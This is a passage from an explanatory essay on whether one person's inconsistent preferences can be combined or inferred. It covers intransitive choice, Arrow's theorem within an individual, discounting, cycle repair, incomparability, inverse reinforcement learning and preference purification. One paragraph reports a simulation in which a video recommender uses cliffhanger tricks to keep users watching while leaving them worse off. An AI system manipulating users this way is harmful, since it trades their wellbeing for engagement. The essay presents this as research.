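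The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because each student compared each pair only once. Y beat Z by 57 votes to 5, but the other two comparisons were much closer, with 39 students choosing X over Y and 33 choosing Z over X. Suppose a student is sure that Y is better than Z, but has no idea how X compares with either, so she guesses. A quarter of the time she will choose X over Y and Z over X, which completes May's cycle. She will never produce the opposite cycle, because that would mean choosing Z over Y. If all 57 students who chose Y over Z had guessed in this way, about 14 would have produced May's cycle.

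In *Transitive mate preferences*, Wang, He and He had participants choose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners for short-term and long-term relationships. They compared four models of transitive preferences with four that allowed intransitive ones, and all the transitive models explained the choices better.

Even if few people choose in this way, it might be reasonable to do so. Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, point out that the same paradox can arise when one person compares gambles. For example, take three gambles that each have three equally likely prizes, in euros:

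- 2, 4 or 9
- 1, 6 or 8
- 3, 5 or 7

If we draw a prize from each gamble, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Someone who always prefers the gamble that is more likely to pay more will therefore have cyclic preferences. Butler and Blavatskyy conclude that intransitive choices can be justified.

But this rule is based only on how often one gamble beats another, not by how much. All three gambles pay 5 euros on average, so a person who cared about the size of the prizes could find them equally good. The two-out-of-three rule for partners has the same flaw, since it gives a slight advantage in looks the same weight as a huge one in wealth.

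### Does Arrow's theorem apply within one person?

Majority voting is only one way to combine criteria, and Arrow's theorem covers many others. In *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker* (1986), the economists Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied it to a person who ranks her options differently from different points of view. In *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?* (1991), Kavka likewise challenged the common assumption that individual choice theory has far fewer problems than collective choice theory.

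We can apply Arrow's conditions to one person's criteria instead of to different people's preferences. If Marta wants a method that meets these conditions for three or more flats, however the flats rank on each criterion, one criterion must be a dictator, meaning that whenever one flat ranks above another on that criterion, it also ranks above it overall.

Letting one criterion be a dictator would be a strange way for Marta to live, even though it harms nobody and so isn't unjust in the way that a dictator among people is. If rent were the dictator, she would accept an extra hour of travel every day to save one euro a month.

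The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in the 1980s that the theorem doesn't apply to moral values that conflict within a person. Part of her argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a criterion, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way. A voting rule has to handle every combination of rankings because voters can change their minds about the same candidates. But 700 euros is always less than 900, so Marta doesn't need a method that also works if rent ranks the flats in the opposite order.

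Marta may still want a method that works for flats she hasn't seen yet. The versions of Arrow's theorem for a single combination of rankings also don't require anyone to change their mind. But they do require us to treat pairs with the same pattern of rankings alike, which is as hard to accept here as it was for Peter and Paul. Marta would have to treat a flat that saves her 300 euros but takes five more minutes of her time the same as one that saves her one euro but takes an extra hour.

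The obvious solution is to consider how large each advantage is. As with groups, this helps only if we can compare the sizes of different advantages. That seems easier within one person than between people, because Marta can ask herself how much more rent she would pay for a shorter journey. Suppose she is considering three flats, and each minute of daily travel is as bad for her as an extra 5, 8 or 12 euros of monthly rent. We can then convert her travel time to euros and add it to the rent.

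| Flat | Rent | Travel | Total at 5 euros | Total at 8 euros | Total at 12 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 700 | 50 minutes | 950 | 1,100 | 1,300 |
| Middle | 900 | 20 minutes | 1,000 | 1,060 | 1,140 |
| Near | 1,000 | 10 minutes | 1,050 | 1,080 | 1,120 |

Any of these rates gives her a complete and transitive ranking, and no single criterion dictates the ranking. But each rate puts a different flat first, so she still has to know which rate reflects her preferences.

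A person can also revise some of their motives in light of others, whereas one voter can't revise another's preferences. Marta may realise that she minds the journey only because it keeps her from her children in the evening, and that it will matter much less once they have left home. Hurley saw deliberation roughly this way, as a search for an account of how our values fit together that matches our judgments in the cases we find clear.

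Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out combining one person's motives, but it does show that she needs more than each motive's ranking of the options. The extra information isn't easy to get. The prices people put on gambles often contradict their choices between them, so we might get one rate from Marta by asking what she would pay for a shorter journey, and another by asking her to choose between flats.

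The order in which someone combines considerations can also affect the result. Nurmi's *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption* describes someone who must appoint one of two professors, A and B, and asks three advisers which is better on each of three merits.

| | Research | Teaching | Funding | Adviser's overall choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | A | B | A | A |
| Second adviser | A | A | B | A |
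| Third adviser | B | B | B | B |
| Majority on each merit | A | B | B | |

Two of the three advisers favour A overall, but B is ahead on two of the three merits. Nurmi concludes that a reasonable person may have no complete preference even between two options. This does not quite follow, because the person could count all nine judgements, which favour B by five to four. But that is a third method, and nothing in the table justifies choosing it over the other two.

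### Motives that discount the future differently

Conflicting motives can also make a person change her plans as a date gets closer. Suppose Marta has two motives, one that multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.5 for each year she has to wait and another that multiplies it by 0.9. If she weights them equally, a benefit a year away is worth (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.70 of its immediate value, and one two years away is worth (0.25 + 0.81)/2 = 0.53.

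She will then choose 10 units of benefit now over 13.5 next year, which are worth only 9.45 to her today. But she prefers 13.5 units in two years, worth 7.16, to 10 units in one year, worth 7. So if she plans to wait for the larger benefit, she will change her mind after a year. Neither motive alone would cause this reversal, because she would always choose the 10 units if she had only the impatient motive and the 13.5 units if she had only the patient one.

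*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2012) shows that adding up motives with different discount factors, each with a positive weight, always produces present bias and never the opposite tendency to become less patient about more distant dates. This happens because the impatient motive's contribution shrinks faster. Marta values the second year at 0.70 of the first, the third at 0.76 of the second and the fourth at 0.81 of the third, and the ratio keeps rising towards 0.9. If someone had motives spread evenly over every discount factor from 0 to 1, the weights on successive years would be 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting.

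Marta could avoid changing her mind by averaging the discount factors themselves and using 0.7 for every year, but she would then sometimes go against both motives. Jackson and Yariv give an example of this that we can adapt to her case.

| | Now | Next year | The year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady plan | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Uneven plan | 24.7 | 6 | 30 |

The uneven plan is better with a factor of 0.5 (35.2 to 35) and with a factor of 0.9 (54.4 to 54.2), but the steady plan is better with a factor of 0.7 (43.8 to 43.6).

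Jackson and Yariv prove that no other way of combining the motives avoids the problem. Suppose each motive has a different discount factor, and the combined preference must rank one plan above another whenever every motive does. If it must also be time-consistent, so that delaying two plans equally never changes which is better, it has to use the discount factor of a single motive. Voting can instead produce intransitive preferences. If all the motives value each year's benefits alike, with diminishing returns, this happens for some combinations of discount factors under any voting rule that never follows one motive's ranking of two plans when all the others rank them the opposite way.

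However, their definition of time consistency requires Marta to use the same function every year, always counting delays from the current date. She could instead fix a weight for each calendar year today and keep to those weights. Next year she would then discount the following year by 0.53/0.70, or about 0.76, and carry out her plan. This gives her one coherent utility function over everything that happens from now on, but the impatient motive's share of the weight falls from 50% today to 36% in a year and 0.3% in ten years. In ten years, Marta may not accept that she should still follow the weights she set today.

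These results show that present bias needn't be a mistake, because it can come from giving weight to two motives that are each consistent. The present bias that experimenters observe may have a different cause, however, since a single motive that favours the present would produce much the same choices.

### Repairing a cycle with the smallest change

If we don't know the motives behind someone's preferences, we could work from the preferences and change as few as possible. niplav (2023), a pseudonymous writer on decision theory, examined several ways to do this. In one, we draw an arrow from each option to every option the person likes less, remove as few arrows as possible to break every cycle, and fill in the missing comparisons to get a complete ranking. niplav proves that this method always gives the rankings that differ from the original preferences in the fewest places.

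There can be several such rankings. Suppose Marta prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. We can reverse any one of these preferences:

- Reversing the first gives B, C, A.
- Reversing the second gives C, A, B.
- Reversing the third gives A, B, C.

All three rankings are equally close to what Marta said, and each puts a different option first. A rule that ignores the options' names can't choose among the rankings, because each option has the same position in the cycle.

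The repair can also be hard to compute. Ten options have about 3.6 million possible rankings, and twenty have more than two billion billion. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that finding the smallest set of arrows to remove is NP-hard in general, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case. Noga Alon proved in 2006 that it remains NP-hard when the person has a strict preference between every two options. But Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy showed in 2007 that in that case we can get as close to the smallest repair as we like in a reasonable time, so computation is less of an obstacle than the ties.

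When preferences form a cycle, we can often choose which one to reverse by asking how strong each is. Suppose Marta prefers A to B with strength 6, B to C with strength 3, and C to A with strength 1. Reversing the weakest preference gives the ranking A, B, C.

Another method, Hodge decomposition, gives each option a score so that the differences between scores come as close as possible to the strengths she reported (in the sense of minimising the total squared error). With three options, an option's score is its total advantage over the others divided by three:

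- A scores (6 − 1)/3 = 1.67.
- B scores (3 − 6)/3 = −1.
- C scores (1 − 3)/3 = −0.67.

This gives the ranking A, C, B, which reverses two of her preferences when reversing one would have been enough. If all three preferences are equally strong, every option scores 0. The method then gives a unique answer only by treating the options as equally good, although Marta never said they were.

A small repair makes sense if the cycles come from slips. According to niplav, Jan Kirchner trained a neural network in 2022 that could recover an underlying ranking even when 10% of the comparisons were noise. But if Marta means all three preferences, reversing only one of them is weak evidence that the resulting ranking is hers. Preferences over gambles are also harder to repair, because they can violate independence as well as transitivity. niplav tried two ways of representing such preferences and found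 neither satisfactory.

### Using preferences about preferences

A person may have views about which of her own preferences should give way when they conflict. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, made these views central to his *Research Agenda v0.9* (2019), which aimed to build a utility function from one person's preferences for an AI system to use as a goal. He saw the function as something we construct, since people's preferences are contradictory, changeable and often undefined, and he aimed for an adequate result rather than a perfect one.

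Armstrong starts with what he calls partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes between imagined situations that differ in a few respects, without thinking about everything else. To combine these preferences, he has to extend them to situations she has never imagined, weight them by their strength and add them together. Her preferences about her own preferences can change the weights, as can her views about how to combine them.

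Suppose Marta wants a cigarette with strength 3 and wants to protect her lungs with strength 2. If we compare only these two desires, she should smoke. But she also wishes she didn't want cigarettes. If we therefore halve the weight of her desire for a cigarette, it falls to 1.5, and she shouldn't smoke. This result seems closer to what Marta would say she wants than a ranking that changes her preferences as little as possible.

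Philosophers had already questioned giving such wishes special authority. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals in having desires about which desires should move them to act. Gary Watson replied in *Free Agency* (1975) that these are themselves just desires, and that it isn't clear why they should count for more than the desires they are about. Marta might also wish she worried less about her health. If we need a further preference to decide between her two wishes, we may need another to decide whether to trust that one.

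In some cases the higher-order preference is clearly the worse one. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery out of sympathy, but believes he is doing wrong and is ashamed. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the case in 1974 to show that sympathy can be a better guide than a bad morality. If we weighted Huck's desires by his opinion of them, his sympathy would count for less and Jim might be caught. We could limit how far such opinions change the weights, but we, not Huck, would be choosing the limit.

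The agenda also needs a common scale for the strengths of very different preferences, much as Harsanyi's sum needs one for different people. The choice of scale can change the result here too. Armstrong could accept this, because he didn't claim that only one utility function would be adequate. But if several are adequate and they imply different choices for Marta, picking one adds a preference she didn't have.

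### Options that a person can't compare

Perhaps we shouldn't try to resolve every conflict between a person's preferences. The philosopher Joseph Raz discussed a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Suppose Marta has thought hard about both and prefers neither. If we raise the lawyer's salary by 100 euros a year, she will probably still prefer neither career, although she certainly prefers the better-paid legal career to the original one. If she had found the two original careers equally good, the raise would have made her prefer law. So she didn't find them equally good, and her preferences are incomplete.

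This is known as the small-improvement argument. One objection is that one career may be better for Marta even though she can't tell which. Ruth Chang replied in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that the argument also works when ignorance seems unlikely, as when someone compares how a cup of coffee and a cup of tea taste to her. Chang thinks such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. John Broome thinks instead that "better than" is vague, so it can be indeterminate which option is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether someone is bald. Neither view gives Marta one definite utility function.

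In 1962, Robert Aumann developed a theory of utility without the completeness axiom, which, according to Nurmi, he considered the most questionable of the usual axioms. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions represents a person's preferences over gambles if those preferences satisfy the remaining axioms, with a suitable version of continuity. The person considers one gamble at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

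For example, suppose the most Marta can say is that a minute of travel is worth between 5 and 12 euros of rent. Each rate in this range gives a utility function. The far flat is better than the near one at 5 euros a minute and worse at 12, so she has no preference between them. Taking 10 euros off the far flat's rent doesn't change this.

But Marta can still use the set to compare some flats. A flat for 880 euros with 30 minutes of travel is 20 euros cheaper than the middle flat and 10 minutes further away. The middle flat is better if a minute is worth more than 2 euros, and every rate in Marta's range is above that, so she prefers the middle flat.

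A set of functions represents Marta's uncertainty about her own trade-offs more faithfully than a single rate of 8 euros would, but it doesn't determine which of the three original flats she should take. It can also leave her open to exploitation. If she has the far flat at 690 euros, she might swap it for the near one, since she doesn't prefer either, and then swap the near one for the far flat at 700 euros. She would end up with the same flat at a higher rent. She can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up. But her choices would then depend on what happened earlier, which conflicts with the principle behind Gustafsson's money pumps that only the future should matter.

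A set of utility functions can't represent cyclic preferences either, because each function ranks the options transitively. It can represent someone whose choices form a cycle only if the cycle arose because she had to choose between options she couldn't compare. One of May's students might have thought Y was better than Z but been unable to compare X with either. If she then picked X over Y and Z over X, her choices would form a cycle even though her preferences didn't. This explanation fits May's counts as well as his own does.

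## Can a person's true preferences be inferred from inconsistent behaviour?

The methods for combining one person's preferences start from a list of what she prefers. Usually we only know what she has done, and some of that may come from mistakes, habit or temptation. If Marta smokes every day but says she wants to quit, she may want to quit and keep giving in, or she may want to smoke and only say otherwise to please her family.

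If we assume that people choose what they prefer apart from random slips, a mistake someone keeps making will look like a preference. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what we could learn from behaviour if we assumed nothing about how people go wrong.

### Any behaviour fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a goal and a planner. The goal is a reward function, which gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner is the rule that turns a goal into behaviour, and it includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. If R is the goal, p is the planner and π is what the person does in each situation, the pair explains her behaviour when

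p(R) = π.

They assume that the observer already knows π completely, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so more observation can't help. The only question is how to divide her behaviour into p and R.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner, meaning a procedure that turns goals into behaviour, connects the two. One such planner ignores the goal and always produces the observed behaviour. A person's smoking is therefore compatible with wanting to smoke, wanting to quit or wanting something unrelated to smoking.

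Three trivial explanations work for anyone:

- She has no goal, so every action has a reward of 0, and her planner produces her actual behaviour regardless.
- Her goal is to do exactly what she does. Each action she takes has a reward of 1, every other action has a reward of 0, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Her goal is to avoid doing what she does. Each action she takes has a reward of −1, every other action has a reward of 0, and her planner perversely picks the lowest.

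We can also reverse the goal in any explanation of a person's behaviour and still explain the same behaviour, if we assume the person has a planner that pursues the opposite of any goal it is given. For example, someone who skilfully pursues wealth behaves exactly like someone who wants to be poor but always chooses the actions least likely to make them poor.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more natural example. Alice is playing poker and has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and trust the odds. Or she may think his confidence means he has those two cards, and want to flatter him by letting him win. Calling is sensible in both cases, though the goals are exact opposites. We could tell the two goals apart by watching her play when she knows what he holds, but only if we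 assume that she would then act sensibly on her goal.

This problem is worse than the harmless freedom to choose a utility function's zero and unit. If we know that a person always acts optimally, we can narrow down her goal by watching her in enough different environments. But watching her in more environments doesn't help if we don't know how she turns her goals into actions.

To see how much harm not knowing a person's preferences could do, suppose a machine has to pick an apple or a cake for Marta, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. If it picks the apple, she could lose as much as 2, because the apple may be worth −1 and the cake 1. If it tosses a coin, her expected loss is at most 1. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017), which Armstrong and Mindermann apply to this problem, implies that no strategy can guarantee an expected loss of less than half the maximum.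 Whatever the machine does, its expected losses under a goal and under the opposite goal add up to the gap between the best and worst results, so at least one of them must be half of that gap or more.

### Do simpler explanations help?

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the goal. They prove that preferring the simplest explanation by this measure doesn't rule out the trivial ones.

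Suppose we have found the simplest explanation of Marta's behaviour. Applying its planner to its goal reproduces her behaviour, and with a few more lines of code we can write any of the three trivial explanations. Each trivial explanation is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest one. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes little more than two minus signs, so an explanation and its opposite are also about equally simple.

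The proof assumes a programming language that can express these steps briefly, as ordinary languages can. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation of Marta is the single digit 0 and every other explanation is very long. No agreed definition of a reasonable language excludes such a design.

Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is much more complex than the trivial ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They argue for this conjecture informally, since a proof would need an exact definition of "sensible". A full account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail, such as how far an arbitrary number shifts her offer for a keyboard and how far it shifts her offer for a bottle of wine. Her behaviour doesn't contain all of this information, because people disagree about what counts as a bias. Judgements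 of rationality vary between cultures and individuals, and some people changed their minds about Allais's gambles after reading an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method without finding one.

Even if the conjecture is false and the sensible explanation is as short as the trivial ones, simplicity won't single it out, because it is tied with them and with its own opposite.

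Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. If we also count the program's running time, the trivial explanations are still among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the goal to be about equally complex would exclude all three trivial explanations, but we could still meet that requirement by using one of them for half of all situations and another for the rest.

### Making assumptions about error

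People infer one another's preferences all the time, and they often agree about what someone wants. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others want and what mistakes they make. They call these normative assumptions, and compare the need for them to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

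Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples of assumptions we make about what people feel and want. If someone is red in the face and shouting insults, we assume he is angry and not enjoying himself. We may also assume that moral values should prevail over tastes when they conflict, or that a person would want to lose her unconscious prejudices. They think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand. Programmers would have to try out some assumptions, see what the machine does and revise them.

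Examining how a person's brain reaches a decision might also help. If we could read the steps by which Alice decides to call, we might find that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, which would suggest that she wants the money. But we would need further assumptions to identify which part of her brain represents the chance of winning.

So the theorem allows us to infer preferences from behaviour if we add assumptions, and the practical question is how accurate those assumptions have to be. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed starting with a planner that is rational apart from random slips, and letting a learning algorithm adjust it to fit a systematically irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann called this a promising first try. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Joar Skalse and Alessandro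 Abate, 2024) suggests that even a slightly wrong assumption about how goals lead to behaviour can make the inferred goal very wrong. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard name for inferring a goal from behaviour.)

Gorman and Armstrong simulated the damage that a wrong goal could do. In their model, a system chooses one of a thousand new videos each day for each of 150 users. A user's chance of watching to the end depends equally on how well the video suits her preferences and how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, work on her. When a system knew everything about the users and only tried to keep them watching, they finished about 77% of the videos, compared with about 46% when a system always picked the video they would like best. But on a scale where 0 is the value of doing something else, users lost about 2.4 with the first system and gained about 3 with the second. These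 numbers follow from the model's assumptions, so they aren't evidence about real users. They do show that a system can get better at predicting and shaping behaviour while leaving people worse off.

### Inferring preferences and biases together

Another approach is to specify a few kinds of error in advance and infer from a person's behaviour which of them she makes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs, random slips and a form of present bias. In their model, a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where a higher k means more impatience. A "naive" person doesn't foresee that she will give in to temptation when she gets close to it, whereas a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it.

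Suppose Marta sets out for a vegetarian café five steps from her home but goes into a doughnut shop on the way, three steps from home. If k is 1, then when she leaves home the doughnuts count for a quarter of their value and the café for a sixth, so she would set out for the café only if it were worth more than 1.5 times as much as the doughnuts. One step before the shop, the doughnuts count for half and the café, now three steps away, for a quarter, so she would give in only if the café were worth less than twice as much. If Marta is naive and made no slips, the café is therefore worth between 1.5 and 2 times as much to her as the doughnuts, even though she ate the doughnuts.

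Evans and colleagues' program takes many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience and error rates, calculates how likely each would be to produce the observed route, and updates their probabilities accordingly. Often several explanations remain. Someone who takes a long way round to the café, bypassing the doughnut shop, may be avoiding temptation. But if the route also passes a noodle shop, she may have wanted noodles and settled for the café when she found the noodle shop closed.

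Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. In one experiment, both saw three trips by the same person, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and took the long way round to the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version without present bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as a mistake. Of the 50 human judges, 54% thought she preferred the café.

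This is close to the program's answer, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly divided. In another experiment, 71 people each explained one of two trips in their own words. For both trips, the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the program rated most likely, though there were only four kinds to rank.

Agreement with human judges suggests that the program's assumptions are similar to theirs, but it doesn't show that those assumptions are right. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard of comparison as a priority for later work. The program also defines a person's preference as what she would want if delay made no difference. Giving in to temptation then counts as an error, but someone else might say that Marta knows best what she wants when she can smell the doughnuts. Treating it as an error is a normative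 assumption, in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, and nothing in the three trips supports it.

### Ranking only what people choose consistently

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to avoid deciding which choices are errors. They count x as better than y for a person only if she never chooses y when x is available, however the choice is framed.

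Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990) tested how students valued a coffee mug under two frames. Some students chose between the mug and various sums of money, and typically valued the mug at $3.12. Others received the mug, then said whether they would sell it back for the same sums, and typically valued it at $7.12. In both groups, each student left with either the mug or the money. Suppose Marta would have given the typical answer in either group.

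| Sum offered | Frame: choose mug or money | Frame: keep or sell the mug | Bernheim and Rangel's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | mug | mug | mug is better |
| $5 | money | mug | none |
| $9 | money | money | money is better |

Marta's choices agree for sums below $3.12 and above $7.12. For sums in between, they conflict, so the ranking doesn't place the mug above or below the money. We could complete the ranking by valuing the mug at the midpoint, $5.12, but neither of her answers supports that number.

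The same rule applies to cycles. Suppose Marta chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, but picks A when offered all three. The rule ranks A above B because she never chooses B when A is available, and B above C because she never chooses C when B is available. It doesn't rank A against C, because she chooses C when offered only those two but A when offered all three.

This ranking can never contain a cycle, provided that she chooses something from every set of options. If A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, she could never choose any of them when all three were available. But the ranking may not be transitive, as the example shows, and then neither a utility function nor a set of them can represent it. If her choices in each frame fit some utility function, and every set of options can appear in every frame, then one option is better than another exactly when it has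 higher utility in every frame. This is similar to Marta's case, where she could only say that a minute of travel was worth between 5 and 12 euros.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking never places an option a person chose below one she turned down, and that any ranking that settled more comparisons would sometimes do so. But their ranking treats a mistake as a preference if the person makes it every time. If Marta always takes antibiotics for a cold, they count as better for her than no treatment, even though she chooses them because of a false belief about viruses.

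To deal with inconsistent choices, Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to exclude some of them, such as those made when someone is confused or manipulated. But the economist has to decide which choices are errors. Suppose a person would choose y over x a day in advance but x over y on the day. Some would trust the earlier choice because temptation hadn't yet set in, while others would trust the later one because people fully appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices alone can't show which one is the error, and would rather keep both and leave x and y unranked.

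We also have to decide what counts as a frame. One test they suggest is to imagine somebody else choosing for Marta. The car's colour stays the same whoever chooses, so it is a feature of the car. Marta's choosing at the last minute doesn't carry over to the other person, so it is part of the frame. They admit that economists may draw this line differently and therefore arrive at different rankings.

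### Learning from people whom the frame doesn't sway

With data on many people, we can learn something about preferences from those who choose the same way in every frame. In *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2020) show what assumptions this requires and apply their methods to automatic enrolment in pension plans.

Suppose 40% of workers join a plan when they have to sign up, and 80% join when the company enrols them unless they opt out. If workers under the two systems are comparable, and making an option the default never drives anyone away from it, then 40% would join under either system, 20% would stay out under either, and the remaining 40% would follow the default. If consistent choices reveal preferences, two thirds of the workers who choose consistently (40 out of every 60) want to join.

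The share of all workers who want to join could still be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on what the people who follow the default want. If their preferences are like everyone else's, the share is two thirds again. But in a model from Goldin and Reck's appendix, people make an active decision only when they expect to gain enough from it. Those who follow the default may then have less at stake or find the decision harder, and their preferences may differ too. To estimate what all workers want, we need to know how their preferences are related to their sensitivity to the default.

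This method goes further than Bernheim and Rangel's, but it estimates only how many people prefer an option. It doesn't show what any particular worker who follows the default wants, or whether she has a preference at all.

### Is there a coherent person beneath the errors?

Many economists assume that a person has true preferences even when her behaviour is inconsistent, and try to work out what she would have chosen if she hadn't made mistakes. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call this "preference purification", a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein rely on this approach in *Nudge* (2008). They recommend steering people away from bad decisions, which they define as decisions people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and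 complete self-control.

Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a mathematical version in 2001. They consider a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about hypothetical medical gambles. Suppose the patient said that living with a certain disability would be as good as a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death. If full health has a utility of 1 and death 0, expected utility theory gives the disability a utility of 0.9. But if his other answers show that he treats a 90% chance as if it were only 70%, as prospect theory allows, the corrected utility is 0.7. An operation with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death has an expected utility of 0.8, so it looks better than living with the disability after the correction, but worse before it.

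The correction helps the patient if he misjudged the probabilities. But if he cares about certainty in the way Allais defended, the doctor is taking a risk with the patient's life that the patient would have refused.

Infante and colleagues object that these methods treat a human being as a rational agent with coherent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts how those preferences appear in behaviour. They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as buying electricity from the more expensive of two suppliers, because we can safely assume that customers would rather pay less for the same product. But we have no such standard for judging whether $3.12 is too little for a mug or $7.12 is too much.

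In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998), workers chose a snack to be delivered at a fixed time a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack when they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier. Being hungry today is a poor reason for a choice about next week. But we can't tell from this whether a worker who would choose an apple after lunch and a Mars bar at five o'clock really prefers the apple.

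Their main argument concerns a man called Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. They imagine a "SuperReasoner" who has Joe's feelings but no limits on his attention, information, intelligence or self-control. He knows how much he would enjoy the cake and how much the fruit would improve his health. But these facts may not settle how he should weigh enjoyment against health. If they don't, SuperReasoner prefers neither option. He still feels drawn to whichever is more prominent, and he makes no error of reasoning by taking it. His choices can therefore be as inconsistent as Joe's.

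If a fully rational person must have complete preferences, SuperReasoner would have to fill the gap by adopting a preference, perhaps arbitrarily. But a preference he invents in order to be rational is no evidence of what Joe wanted all along.

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questioned these criticisms, including the claim that purified preferences have no basis in psychology. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), reports his argument that we can judge Joe's choice without supposing an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then his health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. Hausman also suggested using experiments that present options without bias to find out people's preferences.

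Infante and colleagues respond that Joe's regrets also depend on the context. He may regret eating the cake when he looks in the mirror. But if he had arrived at the cafeteria hungry, with only enough money for fruit, he might have regretted not being able to buy cake. If we ask Joe which of these moods represents his true self, his answer may depend on where we ask him. It also isn't clear what an unbiased experiment would be. Asking people to choose between gambles and asking them to price each one both seem fair, yet the answers often conflict.

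Hausman's approach seems more convincing when nearly all of a person's judgements agree. If Joe regretted the cake every evening and never regretted the fruit, we could reasonably call the cake a mistake, but we would still be assuming that his evening judgements deserve more trust than his choice at the counter. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that we can't avoid such assumptions, though some are much easier to accept than others.

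In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends purification in another way, by distinguishing procedural from structural rationality. Roughly, procedural rationality concerns how someone reasons, and structural rationality concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Beck argues that an account based on structural rationality doesn't need an inner rational agent, which avoids doubtful claims about hidden mental processes. But requiring Marta's preferences to fit together gives her no reason to choose one repair of her cycle over another, or to think that the resulting ranking was hers all along.

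### Valuing opportunity instead

Robert Sugden, one of the three critics, thinks economists should stop trying to find out what people really prefer. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he argued that it is good for people to have more opportunities to get whatever they might want, whether or not their wants are coherent. A cafeteria that sells both cake and fruit gives Joe more opportunity than one that sells only fruit, and we can say so without knowing which he prefers or where the food is on the counter.

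This avoids the problem of inference, but it compares sets of options rather than the options themselves. It doesn't show whether cake or fruit is better for Joe, so it doesn't give him a utility function. It also makes two sets hard to compare when neither contains the other, such as a cafeteria with cake and fruit and another with soup and bread.

Some people would also rather have fewer options. Someone who takes the long way round to avoid a doughnut shop might prefer, when she leaves home, that the shop weren't there. The doctor with the unconscious patient can't leave the choice open, because somebody has to decide whether to operate, and the patient's inconsistent answers may be the best evidence of what he would want.

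## Would people's preferences become coherent, and converge, if they were better informed?

The doctor could ask what the unconscious patient would choose if he fully understood the operation and knew what life with the disability was like. Many philosophers go further and hold that what is good for a person is whatever they would want under better conditions. If those conditions also removed the contradictions from people's preferences, we could base a utility function on the idealised preferences instead of the actual ones.

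### What would you want if you knew more?

People often want things only because they are misinformed. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know the marriage would fail. People also fail to want things they would enjoy, such as a fruit they have never tasted.

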